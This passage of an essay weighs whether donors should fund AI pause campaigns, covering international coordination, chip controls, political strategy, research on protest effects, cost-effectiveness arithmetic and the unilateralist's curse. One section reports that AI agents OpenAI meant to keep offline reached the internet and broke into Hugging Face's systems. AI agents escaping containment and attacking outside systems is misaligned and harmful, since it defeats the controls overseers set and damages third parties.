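If the United States pauses AI development and China doesn't, the pause may only change who builds the dangerous system. Dickens replied in 2024 that China was behind, seemed less interested in racing, and might agree to a treaty, as rival powers have over nuclear weapons. He also argued that it hardly matters who builds the system first, because if alignment is very hard, everyone dies either way, and if the system is fully aligned, it will refuse to help its makers seize power. But this second argument leaves out cases where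 a careful developer could succeed at alignment and a careless one would fail, and in those cases it matters very much who builds it first.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, offers a better answer in a guide for people who want to help without changing jobs. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines that come from a handful of factories and are housed in known locations. A determined American government could easily stop its own companies. It could then try to get China to stop too, using technical briefings, concessions on trade or chips, threats, and sabotage as a last resort. Sabotage could start a conflict between nuclear powers, so a pause that depended on it would be much less attractive than a pause that China had agreed to.

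An international agreement will be hard to get. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Amodei warns that an authoritarian government could cheat in secret. PauseAI acknowledges in its essay that Beijing is reportedly planning a $295 billion network of data centres, though it also points to Chinese scientists who have signed warnings about catastrophic risk. These obstacles make PauseAI's goal less likely to be achieved, but they don't show that it would be harmful, because PauseAI wants a treaty and never asks one country to stop alone.

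Factories could keep making AI chips during a pause. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, a five-year pause would end with 32 times as much as it began with. Companies could then use all of it at once, and AI might improve sharply within months instead of gradually over years, leaving less time to notice problems. People in the field call this buildup a hardware overhang.

Dickens replied that a pause would cut demand for chips, so companies would make fewer. He also cited a report that looked for similar jumps in other industries and found none that matched the prediction. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a more direct solution, which was to build a pause into the chips. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would stop making chips that can train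 new models and, for about ten years, make chips that can only run existing ones. People could keep using AI, and the chip industry would still have products to sell.

This would answer much of the objection, because the stock of training chips would stop growing. But researchers could still spend ten years thinking of more efficient ways to use the chips already in data centres. Governments could reduce the remaining jump by raising the limit on training in steps when the pause ended. All of this depends on controlling the few companies that dominate chip supply, which is easier than watching every laboratory but still requires several governments to cooperate.

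### Whether campaigns can bring one about

PauseAI's essay opens by imagining an expert in Brussels who explains the risk to a member of the European Parliament. She more or less believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about AI. If hundreds had, the same briefing might have persuaded her to act. PauseAI says something similar happened at its conference in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support.

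Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, observed in his earlier career in finance that fund managers who lose money keep their clients only if everyone else lost money too. Politicians have the same incentive to avoid being wrong alone. A visible movement makes it safer for them to say what some of them already believe.

The essay lists five things an international pause would need. PauseAI thinks it can help with three of them: public support that makes signing it rewarding, enough political will in several major powers, and groups able to turn a sudden crisis into political action. It leaves the other two, agreement among experts and leaders and a technical plan ready to use, mostly to policy organisations. This is a modest claim, but it means PauseAI could do its own work perfectly and still fail because others hadn't done theirs.

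Many critics think a pause is politically out of reach. Abramovitch called a meaningful pause "incredibly unlikely", and Dickens agrees. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch originally put the chance of a treaty at about 15 percent, and although recent events have made him more hopeful, his estimate is still well below 50 percent. But an unlikely goal can be worth pursuing if the attempt also produces smaller gains. In May 2025, for example, PauseAI US organised letters asking Congress not to impose a ten-year moratorium on regulating AI. Dickens thinks rules well short of a pause could make one easier later. Monitoring large clusters of chips would make it easier for governments to shut a cluster down, and protected whistleblowers could tell the public when a company is behaving dangerously.

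PauseAI conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without public pressure, after a reader cited an American executive ban on Fable, one of Anthropic's models. But it replied that a measure one president imposes overnight can disappear just as quickly, whereas a treaty has to survive elections. That seems right, and it makes a mass movement more useful for keeping a pause in force than for starting one.

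80,000 Hours and PauseAI also differ somewhat on what kind of pressure works. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 90 percent of congressional staff in surveys say that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Form letters count for much less. PauseAI puts more emphasis on the number of messages, and wants tools that let a supporter register concern in a minute. Staff may overstate how much they listen to constituents, but they have little reason to invent a preference for personal letters over identical ones. Funders should probably treat a count of messages sent as weak evidence that a campaign works.

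### Polarisation and drifting coalitions

A campaign could make a pause less likely by turning it into one party's cause. PauseAI hopes that its nonpartisan approach will prevent this. Its list of ways it could fail includes being mistaken for people who hate technology and being associated with violence. But PauseAI can't control which politicians take up its slogans. In autumn 2026 the best-known members of Congress calling for a pause were Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, while Donald Trump wanted the companies to police themselves. If Republicans come to see a pause as Sanders's idea, careful wording by PauseAI will not help much.

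Jacobine worries about pause groups' allies, who include artists, environmentalists and people who fear for their jobs. Such a coalition may end up demanding rules about image generators that do nothing to prevent extinction. It could even strengthen the largest companies, which can afford licences that independent researchers cannot. Colbourn replied that a pause would help everyone with a grievance against AI. Jacobine's argument is stronger, because a limit on training models above a certain size would not help an illustrator whose work has already been used to train a smaller one. The illustrator therefore has no particular reason to ask for it.

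### Events from July to November 2026

Dickens and PauseAI both expected a shock to matter more than steady persuasion. Dickens wrote in 2025 that most of the expected value of protests came from the small chance that they would grow a lot, perhaps after a frightening incident. PauseAI and Elmore thought that groups had to be ready before such an incident.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave more than 1,000 AI agents a set of extremely difficult tasks and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway, exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Sanders (2026) used the attack to argue in *Pause AI Development NOW* that a superintelligent AI beyond human control would be everyone's problem, not an American or a Chinese one.

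Andrea Miotti of ControlAI soon joined him, arguing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Time, 2026) that governments should ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. The next day, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint, Aguirre welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical measures (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to 24.kg's *OpenAI и Anthropic предложили притормозить гонку за сверхинтеллектом*, and OpenAI has proposed common standards for the industry. In late November, Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

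These events make it harder to call a pause unthinkable. In 2024 Jacobine compared PauseAI's protests to an Extinction Rebellion march in the mid-nineteenth century, long before scientists agreed about climate change. Colbourn thought the late 1980s was a fairer comparison, and after the events of 2026 his date looks much better than Jacobine's. But neither the American nor the Chinese government had slowed AI through regulation when Nautilus published its interview that autumn. Six weeks is also a very short delay, and a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

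It is less clear whether the events strengthen the case for funding campaigns. The attack and the warnings from inside the industry seem to have moved politicians more than any protest did. A campaign adds little if politicians would have moved anyway, but it could add more than at any time since 2023 if they are now undecided and looking for signs of what voters want. PauseAI's theory favours the second possibility, but it is hard to test. The shock PauseAI was waiting for has arrived, and if no treaty follows, the group can say, perhaps correctly, that it never had the money to take advantage.

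### Doubts about particular groups

Some critics object to the campaigners rather than their cause. Abramovitch said that PauseAI's protesters called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil, and that such stunts made the whole field look foolish. Another participant checked the video he had linked and found no one calling them evil. Abramovitch accepted that he might have misremembered. The protesters had chanted that several companies suck and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were reckless. Ben West, who also took part in the discussion, thought this was tame for a protest.

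PauseAI has also made a doubtful claim about the citizens' assembly that followed its London march in February 2026. It wrote in its essay that people who came because of AI's present harms had independently converged on a pause. An attendee disputed this, saying that participants had sat at tables and listed their concerns, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also said that a PauseAI speaker at the march never mentioned extinction. Mistakes like these matter to a funder because most of the information about the groups' achievements comes from the groups themselves.

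Dickens refused to fund Stop AI partly because its founders' reasons for their protests kept changing. In an interview, they said they blocked OpenAI's entrance to stop its staff from building dangerous AI. When the interviewer asked why they had also blocked traffic, which mostly delayed people with no connection to OpenAI, they said it was to raise awareness. Either reason might justify some protest, but people who switch between them probably haven't worked out what they are trying to achieve.

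PauseAI Global's lack of branches in the United States and China also puts donors off. One sympathetic commenter gave it as the main reason for not donating, and guessed that persuading American politicians was three times as likely to lead to a treaty as persuading Australian ones. Members of the Australian branch answered that smaller countries can press both powers without looking like rivals. They added that Australians can't lobby Congress as constituents, which is a good reason for them to volunteer at home but not for donors to fund that work.

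A donor who distrusts one group can fund another, so none of this refutes the general argument, but it does leave donors with fewer groups to choose from.

### The value of the next dollar

Dickens summed up the fifth premise in 2024 by saying that roughly none of the money spent on AI goes to safety, and roughly none of that safety money goes to public advocacy. PauseAI Global has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. It has used that money to build groups in more than 15 countries and hold a London march of about 300 people, which it calls the largest AI safety protest until then. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that the group could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times the resources.

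Another $1 million would barely increase this year's AI safety funding, but it is more than PauseAI Global has spent in its whole existence. The extra money would help only if the fourth premise is true, because a campaign ten times larger has roughly ten times the effect, and if it puts people off, it will put off more of them.

Dickens also argues that institutions' dislike of protest makes it a better choice for individual donors like him, because nobody else will pay for it. Like Gates's claim, this depends on why institutions don't fund protest. If they avoid it because they have noticed a real danger, an individual who funds it has overlooked that danger. PauseAI also admits that the money it raises might otherwise have gone to something better, and says it tries to attract donors who would not have given to AI safety at all.

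### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a campaign raises the chance of an effective pause by 0.1 percentage points, and a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. These are guesses that make the arithmetic easy, not measurements. The campaign then lowers the risk by

*0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.*

The campaign might also backfire. Let *q* be the probability that it makes a pause less likely by the same 0.1 points instead of more likely. The average effect on the chance of a pause is 0.001 × (1 − *q*) − 0.001 × *q*, so the whole estimate becomes

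*fall in risk = 0.0001 × (1 − 2q).*

| Change to the starting guesses | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (*q* = 0) | Falls by 1 in 10,000 |
| *q* = 0.25 | Falls by 1 in 20,000 |
| *q* = 0.4 | Falls by 1 in 50,000 |
| *q* = 0.5 | No change |
| *q* = 0.6 | Rises by 1 in 50,000 |
| Campaign raises the chance of a pause by only 0.01 points | Falls by 1 in 100,000 |
| Pause cuts the risk by only 0.001 points | Falls by 1 in 100 million |

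The last row, which uses Barnett's pessimistic figure for what a pause would achieve, changes the result most. If he is right, no plausible campaign would be worth funding. For a donor who thinks a pause would help substantially, *q* determines whether the campaign does any good. The table assumes that a backfire does as much harm as a success does good. If it does three times as much harm, perhaps because one party turns against AI safety for a decade, the benefit disappears at *q* = 0.25.

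Lowering the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If the campaign cost $10 million, that would be $12.50 per life. No ordinary charity saves lives for close to that little. But almost any AI safety grant looks very cost-effective when its supporters multiply the world's population by a small guessed reduction in risk, so it is more useful to compare the campaign with other AI safety grants.

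If all $1.85 billion of this year's funding cuts the risk by one percentage point, an average $10 million of it cuts the risk by about 1 in 18,500. The campaign cuts the risk by nearly twice as much if it can't backfire, but by less than the research once *q* passes 23 percent, which is well below the level at which the campaign becomes harmful. Even with no risk of backfiring, the campaign achieves less than the research if it raises the chance of a pause by 0.05 points instead of 0.1. The comparison slightly favors the research, because the next $10 million of research probably achieves less than the average.

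A donor who already wants a pause needs to know whether a campaign would make one more or less likely, and by how much. Neither Dickens nor PauseAI has measured this for AI, and the best available substitute is research on other protest movements.

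## Evidence on whether protest and disruption work

Protests mostly happen where a cause already has support, so it is hard to tell what they achieve. If a town holds a large march and later votes the way the marchers wanted, the march may have changed people's minds, or they may have been changing their minds anyway. The best studies use something that affects the size of protests but has nothing to do with politics, usually rain.

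### Rain and the Tea Party

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies for the Tea Party, a new conservative movement that opposed taxes and government spending. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studied 2,758 counties, comparing those that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with those that stayed dry, and adjusting for how likely rain was in each place. Rain keeps some people at home whatever their local politics, so it made rallies smaller in some counties roughly at random.

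In the November 2010 congressional elections, about 15 percent of the population voted Republican in the dry counties, 1.04 percentage points more than in the rainy ones. The Democratic vote barely differed. These estimates imply that in a county of 100,000 people, dry weather led to about 83 more protesters in 2009 and 1,040 more Republican votes a year and a half later, or 12 to 13 per extra protester.

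A rally could have such a large effect only if the people who came went on to involve others, and some evidence suggests they did. Counties with dry weather for the 2009 rallies had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organisers the next year, and the good weather roughly doubled attendance at the 2010 rallies. People in dry districts were also about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, and their representatives in Congress voted more conservatively.

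Rain might have affected the vote in some other way. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 possible ways weather could affect an outcome other than through the variable being studied. Madestam and his colleagues partly addressed this problem by running the same test with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced as large an overall effect, so wet weather in general doesn't explain the result. But rain on the day could have made rallies shorter and duller as well as smaller. In that case, the rallies would still have mattered, but the estimate of 12 votes per protester would be too high.

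### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In 2020 the political scientist Omar Wasow published a study of how black-led protests affected the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He compared similar counties, counting a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles in the two years before the vote. In counties that were 90 percent white, exposure to nonviolent protest was associated with a Democratic vote share about 1.6 points higher. Exposure to protests in which the protesters used violence was associated with a share 2.2 to 5.4 points lower.

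Wasow then used rainfall to estimate the effect of the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that they reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90 percent white. Rain before the assassination, or later in the month when the unrest had mostly ended, had no detectable effect on the vote. Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of Wasow's simulations of the election without those protests.

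Press coverage probably explains part of the contrast. Peaceful protests led to front-page headlines about civil rights, while violent protests led to headlines about riots, and the public's concerns tended to follow the headlines.

Wasow's evidence that violent protests backfired is stronger than his evidence that peaceful ones helped, because he used rainfall as a natural experiment only for the violent ones. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, ignored the result for peaceful protests because activists may have protested more in places where voters were already moving towards the Democrats. But the evidence on violence comes from an unusual time. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the destruction of the 1960s dwarfed anything in recent American unrest, which makes comparisons difficult. Enos and two colleagues had also found an exception to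 Wasow's pattern in Los Angeles, where violent protest moved voters in a liberal direction on some education measures.

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared campaigns in many countries and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about 53 percent of the time and violent ones about 26 percent. Some groups may turn to violence because peaceful methods have already failed, so the gap probably exaggerates how much violence hurts a campaign's chances. Even so, the comparison provides very little evidence that violence would help a campaign against AI.

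### Dickens's review of the research

Dickens wanted to check a literature review by James Ozden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest. He excluded laboratory experiments and simple correlations, which left five natural experiments, studies in which chance produced something close to random assignment. He had given money to PauseAI US the year before and admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work.

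The table uses the figures that Dickens collected. The scales differ slightly between rows.

| Protest | Outcome | Estimated change | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican share of the vote | +1.6 points | Rain may have had other effects |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women's share of the vote | +2.5 points | Rain didn't predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of weather measures |
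| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental protection | +0.9 points | Could be chance |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic share of the vote | +2.7 points | Rain before the protests began seemed to matter too |
| Violent civil rights protests, 1968 | Democratic share among white voters | −5.6 points | Very different circumstances |

Dickens rejected the Black Lives Matter study because six of its nine tests on other dates also showed apparent effects. The Earth Day study did much better on the same kind of test. In its most striking result, which the table omits, places where it rained on 22 April 1970 had more birth defects a decade later, presumably because smaller demonstrations there led to weaker action on pollution. Rain on other days had no such association.

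Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies let Dickens estimate the effect per protester. Together they suggest that if another 1 percent of the population protests, the protesters' side gains about 12 percentage points of the vote. To allow for unpublished studies with disappointing results, he added one imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell to about 6 points, and chance could explain it. He called this test deliberately conservative, but it shows how much the estimate depends on two papers.

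Dickens was 90 percent confident that protests work in some contexts. He was less sure how far this applies elsewhere, because all the protests he studied were large, nationwide and American, and their aims can't have been far outside what the public already accepted. He thought a protest for a more radical position might be more likely to backfire.

He would advise against violence whatever the studies found. He reviewed no studies of nonviolent disruption, so his review gives donors no evidence on whether Stop AI's blockades work.

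The review has its own weaknesses. Dickens had little experience of combining studies, chose some of his methods as he went along, and did not try to reproduce the original results. He also said that no natural experiment had tested whether protests influence policy, although Madestam and his colleagues had done so using votes in Congress. This omission matters to pause campaigners because they want policy change and need public support mainly to achieve it. Ozden and Glover had low confidence that protests influence policy, but the Tea Party result is a reason to be a little more hopeful.

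In the comments on *Protest movements*, one reader objected that their literature review judged the strength of evidence by counting the studies that supported a conclusion. Ten studies can share the same flaw, so their number is little evidence that they are right. The author who replied accepted parts of the criticism and rejected others. Dickens later found that the review had overstated several studies but that its main conclusions held up.

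### Experiments on blockades and vandalism

Researchers who study disruptive tactics mostly use experiments in which people read about a protest and then answer questions. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six such experiments, three of them preregistered, with plans published in advance. Psyciencia, a psychology news site, gives a total of 3,399 participants. They read about protesters from various movements, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. In some versions, the protesters did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

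*The Activist's Dilemma* reports six experiments in which participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, and their previous views made little difference. According to the paper, participants considered the extreme actions immoral and felt less connected to the protesters, so they identified less with the movement. The dilemma is that these actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

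Ozden pointed out that *Feinberg et al., 2020* had every participant read about a protest, whether it was moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear about a quiet march, while a blockade or an attack on a painting can be national news. Suppose a march wins over 2 percent of the 10,000 people who hear about it, and a blockade wins over 0.5 percent of a million. The march would gain 200 supporters and the blockade 5,000.

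Publicity helps only if the average person who hears about the protest becomes more sympathetic. If the blockade puts off 0.5 percent of its audience, it loses 5,000 supporters, and more coverage increases the loss. In a later experiment, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, people read about climate activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. These readers were less willing to join the movement than a control group and less supportive of measures such as a carbon tax. The most extreme tactics reduced support the most.

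These experiments measure only what people say soon after reading one description. A reader might be annoyed by a blockade at first but take the issue more seriously a month later. Months of blockades might also make people angrier than any single article could.

### Radical flanks

A disruptive group can harm its own reputation and still help its allies. The sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect after studying donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements, presents his work as early evidence that radicals can increase support for moderates, who look more reasonable by comparison. Donations may also have grown for other reasons, such as wider sympathy for civil rights, so this history alone can't show whether radicals caused the increase.

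In 2022 experiments using climate and animal rights campaigns, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a group's radical tactics could increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people identified more with the moderates. Willer and Feinberg had also worked on the 2020 experiments, so the two sets of results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

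*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports more mixed results from two experiments using invented newspaper articles. The first had 485 participants and concerned a British campaign for greener university catering. The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. The second had 455 participants and concerned an American campaign against fracking. There, the presence of radicals only reduced support for the radicals themselves, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

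The best evidence from a real protest comes from Britain, where members of the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in late 2022. Researchers surveyed the same people before and after the protests. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* reports that more of them supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, afterwards. Because the same people answered both surveys, the rise can't be explained by the second survey reaching a greener group. But almost anyone in Britain could have seen the coverage, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison, and other news that week might explain the rise.

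Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) probably favours encouraging results, because the fund pays for climate protests. The review cites a finding that American states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, while the number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. Dickens refused to count this kind of correlation, though it might sway a donor choosing between protesters and lobbyists.

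### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in which outcomes they measured. After a protest, people can dislike the activists who blocked their road, think better of a moderate group such as Friends of the Earth, and keep the same opinion of a carbon tax. A dash in the table marks an outcome outside a study's main finding.

| Study of disruptive tactics | The protesters | Moderate groups or wider movement | Cause or policy |
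|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff | Support fell | – | Support fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson, Willer and Feinberg | – | Support rose | – |
| Dasch and colleagues | Support fell in one experiment | Support rose in the other | – |
| Just Stop Oil surveys | – | Support rose | – |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics* | Support fell | No rise for a moderate group | Support fell |
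| Nylund and colleagues | Standing fell | No sign of a fall | No sign of a fall |

The last row comes from Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Nylund and his colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain about either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded a property and sprayed paint on it. The disruptive protest lowered participants' opinion of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it damaged the wider climate movement or its cause.

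The studies agree most that the protesters themselves usually become less popular. They disagree about whether disruption helps moderate groups; Simpson and his colleagues found a benefit, but the preprint found none. They also disagree about its effect on support for the cause, which matters most to a funder. Nylund's samples were small enough to miss a modest loss of support, so his result is weaker evidence than it appears that disruption does not reduce support. On balance, disruption probably reduces support for a cause somewhat among people who hear about it, at least at first. Whether the publicity or the help to moderates makes up for that depends on the movement.

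### Turnout at AI protests

AI protests are still small. In summer 2025, a PauseAI protest in London drew a few dozen people. A march there in February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including the discussion afterwards, according to Transformer. The marchers briefly stopped traffic on a main road near King's Cross. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, predicted that later crowds would be far larger.

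The following month, Stop the AI Race gathered between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to an estimate in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most were men and nearly all were white. The Tea Party's rallies seem to have worked through attendees who then involved people they knew. A crowd drawn mostly from one part of the technology world may find this harder, though some of its members will know people who work at AI companies.

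The London march drew 500 people, while counties that held Tea Party rallies in April 2009 had an average turnout of 815. The bigger difference is that 542 counties held rallies on the same day. To match the Tea Party's national turnout as a share of the population, Britain would need roughly 100,000 to 180,000 people at AI protests. If each London marcher had the same effect as an extra Tea Party protester, the march would produce about 6,000 votes in a city of around nine million.

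### What the public thinks about AI and its opponents

The public is already worried about AI. In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, American voters had a worse opinion of AI, on balance, than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. The research group Seismic found in 2025 that women were more than twice as concerned as men, and that extinction ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group it surveyed. Social Change Lab has found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer's report on the London march.

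A voter who distrusts AI companies might still resent someone who blocks a road. The earlier experiments suggest that many would, since prior views made little difference to people's reactions. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, AI safety groups condemned the attack, while many people on Instagram and Reddit joked about it or cheered. But the people who comment on such a story are not a fair sample of voters, and voters punished the party associated with unrest in 1968.

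A funder could measure the public's reaction to an AI protest directly and at modest cost by surveying the same people before and after it, as researchers did for the M25 protests. For a local march, surveying a similar city without one as well would address the main weakness of the British surveys. The march might be too small for most residents to notice, but that would be useful to know before paying for more marches.

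### How far the results apply to AI

The evidence for peaceful protest comes from movements that were already large and whose supporters had candidates to vote for. Republican candidates, for example, were ready to benefit from the Tea Party. A voter who wants an AI pause has to find a candidate who supports one, and an American election can't directly change what the Chinese government does about a treaty.

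Dickens's calculations suggest that the chance of a peaceful protest backfiring is close to zero if the outcome is measured by votes, and roughly 18 percent if it is measured by popular support for the protesters' aims. Both figures describe mass protests with fairly mainstream aims, so the chance is probably higher for a few hundred people demanding an international halt to AI development. That puts it uncomfortably close to the 23 percent at which the illustrative campaign became a worse use of money than research. A march with a milder demand, such as mandatory safety testing, would be less likely to backfire but would achieve less if it succeeded.

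Pause campaigners have an advantage over many earlier movements because they don't need to persuade most people to worry. Their task is to get worried people to care enough to vote or write to a politician, and protest may be better at this than at changing opinions. In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after months of protest, 48 percent did. The figure then fell almost as quickly, which supports PauseAI's view that campaigners have to be ready before attention arrives.

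This gives disruptive AI protests a better case than they would have in a well-known movement. Feinberg and his colleagues suggested that a little-known movement might consider more extreme action at first to get noticed, then become more moderate to keep its support. But AI was already in the news by late 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from inside the industry. A blockade would add to that attention, but its organisers would lose public support, as they usually do.

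More attention to AI may not mean more attention to extinction either. Many of the London marchers were worried about data centres, artists' work or children. Like Matrice Jacobine, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement could drop existential risk. According to Transformer, he thinks the field's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that groups without organised voters will have no say in the result. McCoy is probably right that concern about extinction needs allies, given its ranking in the Seismic poll.

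The radical flank effect may also be weaker for AI. Friends of the Earth was well known in Britain long before Just Stop Oil's M25 protests, so people who disliked the protesters had an obvious alternative. No moderate AI safety group is nearly as well known. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, says most of the public's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" People who have never heard of the moderate groups can't start preferring them, and may assume that radical protesters speak for the whole field.

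## Funding what other funders have declined

In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several of SFF's speculation granters had supported the organization, but the main round gave it nothing, and PauseAI US had money only until the end of the year. One reader asked what the funders had said, because a refusal by one might be evidence that others should refuse too. The same reader worried that a community relying too heavily on a few grantmakers could miss many good projects. Both concerns are reasonable, so a donor has to weigh the refusal against the chance that the grantmakers missed a good project.

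### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, even if they all want what is best for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, which he could do however many of his neighbours would have advised against it. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

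Their model works for grants. Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good. Each funder's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A funder approves the project if its estimate is above zero, so it makes a mistake only when its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. With *N* independent funders, the chance that at least one approves is

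*P = 1 − (1 − 0.159)ᴺ.*

That comes to about 50 percent for four funders, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased towards saying yes. Their average estimate will usually be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether the project gets money, and it tends to rise as more funders take part.

Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, applies the winner's curse to philanthropy. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, if other funders could have paid for a project, your grant makes a difference only when none of them wanted to. They may have known something you don't, so their reluctance should lower your opinion of the project.

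### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The obvious first step is to share evidence and reasoning, though people often still disagree after a full discussion.

Funders who can't talk to each other can raise their own standards instead. Each one imagines that its estimate is the highest and that everyone else has declined, then asks whether it would still go ahead. In the paper's example, where the true values of projects vary around zero about as much as funders' errors in estimating them, the best threshold for funding a project is an estimate of 0.54 with two funders and 1 with four. With four funders, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone funds a project worth −1 from 50 percent to 9 percent, while the chance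 that someone funds a project worth +1 falls only from 99.9 percent to 94 percent.

Funders can also let the group decide while privately disagreeing with it, by following an existing law or custom or by holding a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the bias, but it would be hard to get anyone to agree to it. American microbiologists decided collectively in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

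The table applies the same assumptions to five funders and compares a harmful project with an equally beneficial one.

| Rule | Chance that a project worth −1 gets money | Chance that a project worth +1 gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder may pay for it | 58% | 0.01% |
| The first funder to look decides, and the rest defer | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Every funder must approve | 0.01% | 58% |

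If any funder could veto a project, good projects would be as hard to fund as bad ones are to prevent when any funder can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues consider this the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and one of their examples is the veto held by the UN Security Council's permanent members. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* made a similar point about funders. The curse is a reason to worry about funding bad projects, but central control can also block good ones, and it isn't obvious which mistake does more harm.

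Majority voting does best in the table, but AI safety funders don't usually vote on each other's grants. A funder that rejects whatever another has already rejected is following the second rule. That protects the field from many bad projects, but it gives the first funder to review a project a great deal of power. If that funder declines a good project, nobody corrects the mistake.

### How well pause campaigns fit the model

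The percentages assume that funders share a goal, make independent errors, and can each act alone in a way the others can't undo. Pause campaigns only partly meet these conditions.

A single donor can keep a small group going. After the 2024 appeal, one person gave PauseAI US a bitcoin, then worth $90,000, or three fifths of the money it sought for the next six months. But a national campaign would need much more money, probably from several donors, so a single optimistic donor couldn't launch one without persuading others.

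Funders' goals differ more than the model allows. Someone who thinks a five-year delay would lead to millions of deaths may refuse to fund a pause campaign because they expect it to succeed. Their refusal isn't evidence that the campaign is incompetent, and a donor who wants a pause might even find the refusal encouraging.

Lawful protest is easier to undo than some kinds of stunt. If a small march with police permission achieves nothing, its funders lose a modest sum and can decline to pay for another. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions but doesn't disappear, because people waste resources undoing each other's work. For example, one funder might pay for protests outside a laboratory while another pays to rebuild relations with its staff.

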